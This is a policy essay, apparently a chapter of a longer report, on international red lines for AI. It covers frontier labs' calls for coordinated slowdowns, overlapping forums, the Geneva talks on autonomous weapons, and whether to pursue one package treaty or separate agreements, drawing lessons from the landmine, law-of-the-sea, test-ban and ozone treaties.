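The companies themselves now argue that individual promises are not enough. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Their statement asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

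OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further on 30 November by proposing shared limits that a developer could pass only by showing adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to focus on whether people can monitor a model properly. It has suggested perplexity as one measure, but has not said where the first limit should be or what a developer must do to pass.

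There is some evidence that OpenAI means what it says. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause also shows why it wants an agreement, since a company that stops alone loses ground to competitors that continue. But the promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate resembles the one made in Seoul, which OpenAI and others have since weakened. An agreement would improve on the Seoul promise only if the companies accepted the same limit and let someone else decide whether they had met it.

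An outside judge would also make conditional promises easier to keep. Suppose five companies each agree to stop if they believe the other four have stopped. Together they must make 20 judgements about one another. If each judgement has an independent 90 per cent chance of being favourable, the probability that all five stop is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If they all trust one inspector, who gives a single verdict on each company, five favourable verdicts are enough, and the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

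Companies cannot easily agree to delay better models without governments' help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and such an agreement might fall under that ban even if its purpose was safety. Governments could grant an exemption or write the limit into law. They could also force a company to admit inspectors and stop it from leaving the agreement if it fell behind.

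A summit would be a reasonable place to announce such an agreement because companies and governments both attend. Seoul's main advantage was speed: nine months later, most of the signatories had published frameworks, whereas the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention has spent nearly four years on one report. A summit text could also be narrower than OpenAI's proposal:

> No signatory will publish the weights of a model if a tester accepted by all signatories finds that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

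This would be a real red line, because it leaves out "unless adequately mitigated" and takes the judgement away from the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose little by accepting it, since they sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. It would restrict developers that publish their best models, such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which did not sign even the weaker promise in Seoul. China's government could require them to comply, so countries that wanted to set this red line at a summit would need its agreement first.

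## When several forums claim the same red line

AI help with biological weapons is now a subject for the Australia Group, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Security Council and the companies that signed up in Seoul. Most other red lines also have several possible forums, and usually none can overrule the others. The overlap can be useful because one objector can rarely stop work everywhere at once, but it does not guarantee a result. For example, most governments have voted at the General Assembly four years running for action on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Russia and the United States have meanwhile held up binding rules in Geneva.

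### Seeds, gases and regime complexes

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions that deal with one subject and have no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who controls the genes of crops. In 1983 governments at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) agreed to treat seeds as a common heritage that any country's breeders could use. Over the next two decades governments wrote different rules in other forums. The World Trade Organization (WTO) required its members to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity gave each state authority over the genetic resources on its territory. In 2001 governments returned to the FAO and agreed on a treaty for sharing the main food crops.

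Raustiala and Victor argued that when several forums cover the same field, existing rules in one always limit what negotiators can agree on in another. A government that dislikes a rule may also deliberately get another forum to adopt a contrary one, then use the contradiction as a reason to reopen the original. National officials settle many of the remaining contradictions when they have to apply both sets of rules.

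Robert Keohane and Victor were more optimistic in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They thought a loose set of agreements could suit climate policy better than a single treaty, because governments could use different rules for different problems and change one agreement without reopening the others. They also warned that a regime complex can become chaotic, and proposed judging one by qualities such as coherence, accountability and fairness. A later agreement supports their optimism. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. India had argued for years that these gases belonged in the climate talks, but the Protocol already had a fund for poorer countries and experience with the manufacturers.

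Seeds and climate each had binding treaties with very wide membership, whereas most AI agreements are political commitments. AI forums therefore create fewer legal duties that could contradict each other, and their conflicts are mostly about definitions and who should write the rules.

### How governments choose and change forums

Forum shopping means choosing the existing forum most likely to give the desired result. Marc Busch studied it in trade disputes in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007). Canada, Mexico and the United States could take complaints against each other to either the WTO or the panels of their regional agreement, NAFTA. Busch argued that they considered the precedent a ruling would set as well as their chance of winning. The United States challenged Canada's restrictions on foreign magazines at the WTO because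 a ruling there could help it in disputes with many other countries. Mexico took a complaint about American duties on brooms to NAFTA, where a ruling would affect only the three member countries.

Governments can make the same calculation about a red line. In the third week of November 2026, the United States resisted a mandate in Geneva for binding rules on autonomous weapons, and its Treasury secretary announced the understanding with China on military AI. The bilateral promise restrains America's main rival, creates no precedent for other countries, and leaves the two governments to interpret it. Nobody outside the administration can know whether officials reasoned this way, but that reasoning would make the two positions consistent.

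Forum shifting, which Laurence Helfer calls regime shifting, means moving a negotiation from one forum to another. His *Regime Shifting* (2004) traces two such moves in intellectual property. In the 1980s, the United States and European governments moved the subject from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the world trade talks. There they could offer access to their markets in return for stronger patents, and the resulting 1994 agreement could be enforced with trade penalties. Developing countries then raised their objections in bodies for health, farming, biodiversity and human rights, where they had more allies. Those bodies produced mostly non-binding texts, but developing countries used the arguments when they returned to trade negotiations at the World Trade Organization. In 2001, its members declared that the agreement should not stop governments from protecting public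 health.

Governments did not repeal the old rules in either move. WIPO's older conventions stayed in force, and so did the 1994 agreement after its critics moved to other forums. Forum shifting therefore usually adds new rules alongside the old ones, and a state that dislikes the new rules can keep citing the old. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons left the Geneva talks, the states that stayed could still write a weaker text there.

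### The argument over one AI institution

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines whether such overlap is good for AI, using six considerations drawn from the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. The last column applies each consideration to red lines.

| Consideration | Favours a central institution? | Effect on a red line |
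|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | A strong body can get trade and security institutions to respect its prohibitions |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Small states can afford to attend one set of meetings |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | Founding the body takes years, and it may not adapt when the technology changes |
| Breadth or depth | No | Strict rules put states off joining, and rules that suit everyone may forbid little |
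| Forum shopping | Depends on design | A state cannot escape to a weaker forum, but supporters cannot escape a blocked one |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | One body can keep definitions consistent, though separate bodies sometimes manage it too |

"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" concluded that a well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could help, but that "locking-in an inadequate structure may pose a fate worse than fragmentation". It predicted that fragmentation would continue for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate institutions began to coordinate.

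Later work has mostly accepted that fragmentation will last. Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) that rivalry between the major powers makes a new central body unrealistic, and that governments should strengthen the institutions they have. The best evidence for a central body came from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which found that seven countries had joined all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined and 118 had joined none. The report still did not propose an agency with enforcement powers, but it said governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

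If a central body worked by consensus, Russia's objection on weapons could also hold up every other AI subject. Majority voting would give the United States even less reason to join.

### When overlap helps and when it harms

A second forum can help in three ways. Governments can use it to try out ideas before anyone has to commit to them. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, do this for military AI. IGF's *The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weopon Systems* (2024) quotes a speaker at a UN internet conference who called them an "incubator for ideas". A second forum also keeps governments working on a subject when the main one does very little. The November 2025 annual meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.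 That same month, the General Assembly's First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again. Finally, governments can use a second forum to get round a veto, as they did when the Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban.

Conflicting definitions are the most common harm. In 2018 China told the CCW that it would count a weapon as an unacceptable autonomous weapon only if, among other conditions, nobody could stop it once it was running. A Geneva draft of May 2025 instead covered weapons that can select and engage a target without a person intervening in those tasks. Suppose a drone picks out a vehicle and attacks it on its own, but an operator can recall it by pressing a button. Only the Geneva draft covers this drone. If one forum adopted the Chinese definition and another adopted the Geneva draft's, a manufacturer could add the button and market the drone as compliant.

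Weaker rules can also displace stronger ones, because a government under pressure to act can join the easier agreement and say it has done its part. Every extra forum also takes up small delegations' time. The 2026 calendar for autonomous weapons includes two expert sessions, a preparatory committee and a review conference in Geneva, plus the First Committee in New York. A diplomat who also covers biological weapons and cyberattacks cannot attend both sets of talks on those subjects from 7 to 11 December, because they coincide.

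### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In 2013, a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, told the Human Rights Council that governments should suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. Governments referred the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because it was a disarmament question, according to IGF. The CCW's parties held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and then created a formal expert group.

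The group works by consensus, and its progress is easiest to follow in the wording of its instructions.

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | To "discuss the questions" that the technology raises |
| 2021 | To "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | To "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

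The 2021 wording comes from a UN (2022) document, and the 2023 wording from the UN's *Final report* (2025) of the parties' annual meeting, which repeated it. The verb is the same in 2021 and 2026, so the parties have hardly moved toward negotiating in five years. But their work has shifted from possible measures in 2021 to parts of an agreement in 2023, and now to the agreement itself.

For long stretches, the group made even less progress. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* notes that it could not agree on a report in 2021. In 2022 it only repeated its mandate for the following year, and Reaching Critical Will reported that Russia would accept only 10 days of talks when many others wanted 20. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* named India and Russia as the main opponents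 of negotiations that year, and said both had also tried to exclude campaigners from the meetings.

Supporters of a treaty then also took the issue to the General Assembly. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition. That December, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The Secretary-General's report of August 2024 drew on submissions from more than 73 countries.

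The Assembly has a wider membership than the CCW, which has 128 parties, according to ABC News. Iran, which exports attack drones, is not a party to the convention. But opponents limited what the Assembly did. Its second resolution, in 2024, called for talks in New York open to every state. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* reports that states opposed to leaving Geneva pushed hard, and the talks lasted only two days.

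In Geneva, meanwhile, the expert group was making progress on a draft. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair told the United Nations preparatory committee that members had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Geo News, said that nearly 130 countries had accepted the text, which defines these weapons, and described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty campaign group Lex International, calls the report heavily watered down.

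### The last night of the review conference

The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with that report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. A clear majority supported finishing a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish it in one year. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, opponents had put every operative part of the proposal in brackets.

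Løvold gives a detailed account of the final hours, which diplomats spent in closed session:

1. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
2. During the night this became a plain "protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".
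4. By 3:30 both had gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

Løvold wants a treaty, which may have influenced his judgement that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, but the Associated Press report in ABC News matches his account of the outcome. It quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome both a "significant achievement" and a glass half full or half empty. For the first time, the parties have a date and a mandate to write an instrument. They have not agreed that it will be binding or that it will prohibit anything, and any one of them can still block its adoption.

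### Whether votes in New York changed the talks in Geneva

The timing is some evidence that the Assembly's resolutions helped. The First Committee first voted on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, and about two weeks later the CCW's parties agreed to work on the elements of an instrument. Opponents also limited the New York talks to two days, which they probably would not have done if they thought such talks made no difference.

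But the votes show no growing pressure, since support was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. The committee approved the first resolution, in 2023, by 164 votes to 5. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives 161 to 3 for 2024, and its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives 156 to 5 for 2025. In autumn 2026 the result was 163 to 5, according to Legal AF's *U.N. Faces PRESSURE to REIGN IN AI Before It's TOO LATE* (2026). The United States voted for the first two resolutions but opposed the third, in 2025. Support grew instead in the Geneva talks, where the number of states ready to negotiate on the draft rose by two-thirds in a year.

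A simple model helps to explain why an objector can ignore so many votes. Let *c* be what it would lose by accepting a text, *s* what it would lose if the others wrote a treaty without it, and *q* the chance that they will do so if it blocks them. The objector should accept the text when

*c* < *q* × *s*

Suppose the objector would lose 10 points in reputation, arms sales and influence over the rules from an outside treaty. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the others will leave, it will accept only texts that make it lose less than 2 points. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, it will accept losses of up to 6.

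The resolutions probably did little to raise *q*, because they kept sending the work back to Geneva. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's experts to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the campaign's summary. *s* is not large for Russia either, since it never joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions and uses both weapons in Ukraine. The remaining variable was *c*, which the majority reduced on the last night in Geneva by removing one provision after another until Russia could accept the rest.

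### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners have twice got a treaty after the CCW disappointed them. Human Rights Watch (2022) studied both cases as models for autonomous weapons.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. The United States preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member could have blocked a ban. Canada and its partners went ahead, and at the final negotiations in Oslo they adopted a rule allowing decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it, and did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

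Norway used the same method on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When the CCW's review conference failed to start negotiations in November 2006, Norway announced that it would hold its own. The treaty was finished in Dublin in May 2008, with 107 states taking part. Most importantly for autonomous weapons, the outside negotiation changed the position of the CCW's parties while it was still under way, which years of complaints had not done. In November 2007, a year after refusing, they agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, the same word that Russia rejected in 2026.

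By 2011 the CCW had a draft protocol, backed by the United States, that would have banned outright only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them members of the new treaty, refused to accept it because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate. The CCW decides by consensus, so their refusal blocked the draft and, in this case, protected the stricter treaty.

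Both treaties changed what many states did, even though the largest military powers did not join. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen do now. The treaties are fragile when members feel threatened by a state that has not joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. That same year, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the mine ban.

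Autonomous weapons are harder to control by treaty than mines. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, whereas a software update can make an ordinary drone autonomous. Armies had come to see mines as useful but replaceable, but the major powers expect autonomy to be central to future wars. By the time Canada acted on mines, doctors and deminers had also documented thousands of civilian injuries. A treaty without the main producers would therefore probably do less for autonomous weapons than the mine treaty did for mines.

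The CCW can succeed when the major powers are willing. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, which the ICRC cites as a case for acting early. The United States dropped its own programmes that year, so it gave up little by accepting the ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that treating anything short of a ban as failure may hide points on which states already agree. September's definition is some evidence for this. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argues that the same years in Geneva are a necessary stage before supporters leave, because repeated vetoes shame the states that use them and unite the rest. That argument is a weaker reason for two more years of talks than it was for the first few.

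### Working in more than one forum

**Every forum should use the same definition.** Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should copy the definition that the expert group adopted in September 2026, even if they dislike parts of it. Russia and the United States joined that consensus, so neither can easily say that a later treaty invented its own terms. If the definition leaves something out, such as weapons that destroy equipment without killing anyone, negotiators can add a separate provision without changing the shared wording. Representatives can also present one forum's text in another. At the New York consultations, a Dutch representative read out the Geneva group's mandate and explained its "carefully crafted formula", as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records.

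**Settle in advance which agreement prevails.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when states have joined two treaties on the same subject, the later one generally prevails if they conflict and neither treaty deals with the point. A government that had joined a strict ban in 2027 and a weak Geneva protocol in 2028 might then argue that the protocol had loosened its duties. The plant treaty of 2001 shows how not to prevent this. Its preamble declares that the treaty changes no rights or duties under other agreements, and then that this creates no hierarchy among them, so each side can quote the half it likes. A clearer clause could read:

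> Nothing in this agreement permits what another agreement forbids. A state that has joined two agreements on the same weapon will follow the stricter rule.

The Vienna Convention does not cover political commitments, which makes such a sentence even more useful for most AI red lines.

**Learn to recognise a stalled forum.** A slow forum may still be getting somewhere, so the number of years is a poor guide. There are better signs:

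- The parties renew a mandate without changing it, as in 2022.
- They argue about agendas and the length of meetings instead of the text.
- The text becomes weaker while support for it grows.
- The objector will not name any wording it could accept. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

The CCW showed all four at some point between 2022 and 2026. But its experts also agreed on a definition and its parties agreed to write an instrument, so supporters have some reason to use the next session while preparing an alternative.

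**Decide beforehand when to leave.** Guterres set a deadline of 2026 for autonomous weapons, but no government had promised to do anything if states missed it. Canada named a date and a place, which made its threat credible. Supporters could do the same now:

> If the Geneva talks have not produced a draft protocol containing a prohibition by 31 December 2027, we will open negotiations in March 2028 in a host country named below. We will use the Geneva definition and decide by a two-thirds majority.

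Before signing such a pledge, governments should ask what their agreement would achieve if the objector never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would at least restrain its members and shrink the market for the weapons. A ban on releasing models that give serious biological uplift would achieve much less if the United States or China stayed out.

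## One comprehensive treaty or several separate agreements

Most AI red lines would do some good even if governments never agreed on the others, so it usually makes sense to adopt each one as soon as enough countries will accept it. A limit on training is the main exception, because it would achieve much less if companies could still publish powerful models for anyone to build on. Red lines may also need to be combined when two governments each want a rule that the other dislikes. The historical record mostly supports starting with narrow agreements, but the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 may have delayed a full ban by decades.

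### Arguments for adopting each red line separately

With separate agreements, the benefits begin early. A promise by the nuclear powers to keep one source of warning free of AI would reduce the risk of a war started by a false alarm, even if talks on autonomous weapons took another ten years.

Each separate agreement also faces fewer vetoes. If all the red lines were negotiated together under a consensus rule, Russia's objection to binding rules on autonomous weapons could block every red line instead of only that one. With separate negotiations, a state that objects to a red line might not belong to the forum negotiating it, and so would have no veto there.

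Large packages are also slow to negotiate. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018) surveys research on issue linkage, or bargaining over different subjects together. Adding issues or countries makes a deal harder to reach, which may explain why governments link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. Packages can also contain many promises that nobody can enforce. One study in the survey compared 14 European Union trade agreements with 14 American ones. The European agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside world trade rules, but many of those provisions had no legal force.

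Small agreements also let governments learn whether the other side keeps its word. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the test ban that August, and had negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1968. Each agreement may not have led to the next, but by then each government had some experience of the other's compliance.

### Arguments for a package

A package deal lets governments trade concessions. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to curb its oil imports, though each had resisted its own commitment when it was considered separately. Putnam (1988) considers this the clearest case of a summit that left everyone happier than before.

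A single treaty could also close the gaps that appear when several forums define a dangerous model differently, and it could have one team of inspectors. Under separate agreements, several bodies might each demand access to the same company's model weights, and every extra copy or connection would give thieves another chance to steal them.

Separate agreements can share an inspectorate, which weakens the argument about inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and with several regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. A single AI testing body could work for several agreements, as long as their members trusted it.

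Supporters of a package also worry that an easy agreement will use up the political pressure for a hard one. A package prevents this by making governments accept the hard parts to get the easy ones.

### A trade between two red lines

Suppose states A and B are considering two prohibitions. The first would stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. State A favors it because A's companies keep their best models private, while B's companies compete by publishing theirs. The second would ban training runs above a certain size. State B favors this one because it would stop A from extending its lead.

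| Agreement | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Publication ban alone | +5 | −2 |
| Training limit alone | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

State B would block the publication ban, and State A would block the training limit. Both would accept the pair, since each gains 5 and loses 2.

The result assumes that each state can veto, that gains and losses can be added together, that neither state can compensate the other in some other way, and that both expect the agreement to hold. It also depends on the sizes of the losses. If each state lost 6 from the rule it disliked, the two rules together would give each a net loss of 1, and combining them would not help.

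The two rules would also have to start on the same day. If the publication ban came first, A would already have its 5 points and would drop to 3 by accepting the training limit, so it would have a reason to stall. Conconi describes a similar finding that a country that exports polluting goods gains from settling trade first, because free trade commits it to pollute more and so strengthens its bargaining position in the later environmental talks.

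Once both rules are in force, B can threaten to resume publishing if A exceeds the training limit. The threat is weaker than it looks in the table, because a dangerous model published by B's companies would put B's own people at risk. Linked penalties also don't always improve compliance. If the two issues are alike in every way, and so are the two governments, linking doubles the penalty for a breach. But it also doubles the temptation to cheat, because a government that expects to lose both agreements for breaking one may as well break both.

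More countries make the trade harder. Suppose state C would lose 1 point from each rule. If adoption required consensus, C could block a deal worth 6 points to A and B together, unless they gave it something worth more than 2. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models trade and pollution talks. In that model, requiring agreements to cover both subjects sometimes helped cooperation and sometimes made no difference, but it could also destabilise an agreement that would otherwise have lasted. Sebenius points out in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that a strong state can also use linkage to get one-sided gains.

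### Five red lines and one package

Suppose five red lines are negotiated in five forums, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of adoption. The expected number adopted is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, but the chance that all five pass is only 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If a package containing all five has a 15 per cent chance, the expected number adopted is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75.

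If each red line is worth one point by itself, the separate talks are better, with an expected value of 2 against 0.75 for the package. The package would need a 40 per cent chance of success to match them. But if the lines are worthless unless all five are in force, the package is better, because it is about 15 times more likely to bring all five into force.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each line is worth 1 point alone and the complete set adds a bonus of *b* points. The separate talks are then worth 2 + 0.01*b* and the package 0.75 + 0.15*b*. The package is worth more only if *b* is above about 9, so the complete set must be worth at least 14 points even though its parts add up to only 5.

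These figures assume that the five forums reach their decisions independently, which is unlikely when the same governments sit in most of them. Suppose instead that relations between the major powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and that each line has a 70 per cent chance when they are good and 10 per cent when they are bad. Each line's average chance is still 40 per cent.

| Approach | Expected number adopted | At least one adopted | All five adopted |
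|---|---|---|---|
| Separate talks, independent | 2 | 92% | 1% |
| Separate talks, shared political climate | 2 | 70% | 8% |
| One package | 0.75 | 15% | 15% |

If the same political climate affects all the separate talks, they are more likely to produce every agreement than if their outcomes were independent. This weakens the case for a single comprehensive treaty. However, the talks are also more likely to produce no agreement at all.

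The choice between one treaty and several depends mainly on which red lines are useful on their own. A rule on nuclear warning clearly is useful alone. So is a ban on cyberattacks by AI agents that choose their own targets, because every government that complies makes attacks rarer. A ban on publishing models that give serious biological uplift would also help without the others, provided it covered every capable developer. A training limit is less useful alone, because outsiders could build on published models, so it belongs in the same agreement as a publication ban.

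### The law of the sea

Governments have tried both approaches in ocean law. In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted four separate conventions, on the territorial sea, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf, and an optional protocol on disputes. Each state could join whichever it liked. The International Law Commission's *Law of the sea* records that by October 2003 the conventions had between 37 and 62 parties each, compared with 143 for the single convention that followed in 1982. This comparison exaggerates the single convention's advantage, since a state that had joined it had little reason to join the old ones. But the separate conventions also did not set the width of the territorial sea, and a second conference in 1960 failed to agree on one.

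The third UN conference on the law of the sea, which opened in 1973, negotiated the whole subject as a package deal. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, argues that states' widely differing interests made this approach both necessary and slow. The finished convention gave coastal states rights over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and ships and aircraft a right of passage through international straits. Each group could accept clauses it disliked because it gained more from the whole text than it lost.

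Disagreement over deep seabed mining nearly caused the package deal behind the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to fail. Ronald Reagan's administration took office in 1981 and rejected the mining rules after years of negotiation. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions and the United States against. On the first day, 117 states signed it (United Nations, 2014). States could not opt out of individual parts unless the text expressly allowed it, so most industrialised countries stayed out of the whole convention because of the mining chapter.

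In July 1994 the UN General Assembly voted 121 to none, with 7 abstentions, to adopt the *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which changed the seabed mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention took effect that November, 27 years after Malta's ambassador first raised the subject. It had 166 parties by late 2014, but the United States has never joined.

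The convention has been a success for shipping and fishing, and even countries outside it generally judge each other's conduct by its rules. The mining chapter is the closer comparison for AI because it concerned a future technology that only a few rich countries could develop. Those countries refused to accept limits written by a majority that could not develop it. A package on AI would also have to survive changes of government, since nine years of negotiation would span at least two American presidential elections.

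### The partial test ban

Early proposals for a nuclear test ban failed partly because governments tied them to other demands. Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that the Soviet Union first suggested a ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base. Dwight Eisenhower's 1957 proposal also required an end to producing nuclear material for weapons.

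In September 1961 the United States and Britain offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect without inspectors. The Soviet Union insisted on a full ban. The following year, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. When the Soviet Union finally accepted a partial ban in July 1963, it tried to attach a non-aggression pact between the two blocs. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the American and British negotiators paid lip service to the pact and concentrated on the test ban.

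There is good evidence that the partial ban then delayed a full one. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public, and Kimball and Boese conclude that pressure for a full ban eased once the most visible tests stopped. John F. Kennedy had also won his military chiefs' support by promising an ambitious programme of underground tests. Yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 600 tests by the end of 1963 and about 1,450 afterwards. The world averaged 46 tests a year from 1951 to 1963 and 52 a year from 1964 to 1990. In 1991 other parties to the treaty held a conference to try to turn it into a full ban, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and, as founders, could veto it.

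But a full ban was probably out of reach in 1963. The United States had reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five. Nikita Khrushchev, who had earlier offered two or three, told the negotiators that July that he would not allow any. The realistic alternative to a partial ban was more testing in the open air. Burr and Montford cite a tentative official estimate from 2001 that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also credits the treaty with laying the groundwork for a full ban, although that took another 33 years to negotiate.

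The full test ban of 1996 has had mixed results too. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports 188 signatures, but nine states whose ratification the treaty requires have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. Still, North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear test explosion since 1998.

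The partial ban probably did lengthen the wait, but it was still worth having because stopping fallout was valuable in itself. In the example with five red lines, separate agreements also remain the better choice even if an early success makes later ones less likely. Suppose that adopting the easiest line halves the other four lines' chances, from 40 to 20 per cent. The expected number adopted falls from 2 to about 1.7, still more than twice the package's 0.75. Even if adopting the easiest line reduced the others' chances to zero, the expected number would be about 1.4.

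A ban on publishing AI models could repeat the history of underground testing. Companies would keep building more powerful models in private, and governments might win their support by promising not to restrict that work, as Kennedy did with his generals. The public would see fewer dangerous releases and might lose interest in limits on development. Negotiators could reduce this risk by setting a date in the publication ban for talks on training. The 1963 treaty promised further negotiations on a full ban but set no deadline.

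### The ozone agreements

Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer in two stages. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out. The parties have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the Protocol controls, and UN scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

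Two legal details helped. The Protocol needed ratification by only 11 states, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so it took effect on 1 January 1989 with the main consuming countries already in it. The parties can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without each country ratifying the change. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

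The design of a framework convention followed by protocols has worked less well outside ozone. The 1992 climate convention was also a framework, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has the same design, and its consensus rule has let Russia hold up a protocol on autonomous weapons. Ozone negotiators also had the advantage that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, while nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model.

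AI also advances much faster. The Montreal Protocol came 30 months after the Vienna Convention. In that time, at the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would become 20 to 180 times as long.

### Limits first, conditions later

Finke proposes reversing the order used for ozone. Governments would limit the computing power used in training from the start and decide later when to relax the limit. Most proposals assume the limit will eventually end, but few specify how. Finke surveyed eight treaties and treaty systems on arms and the environment. They mostly regulate how an unhappy member may leave, and none contains a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved.

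He calls a test for raising the limit a "relaxation condition." He grades the main candidate conditions partly on whether they track the real risk and whether everyone could see that developers had met them.

| When governments would raise the limit | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
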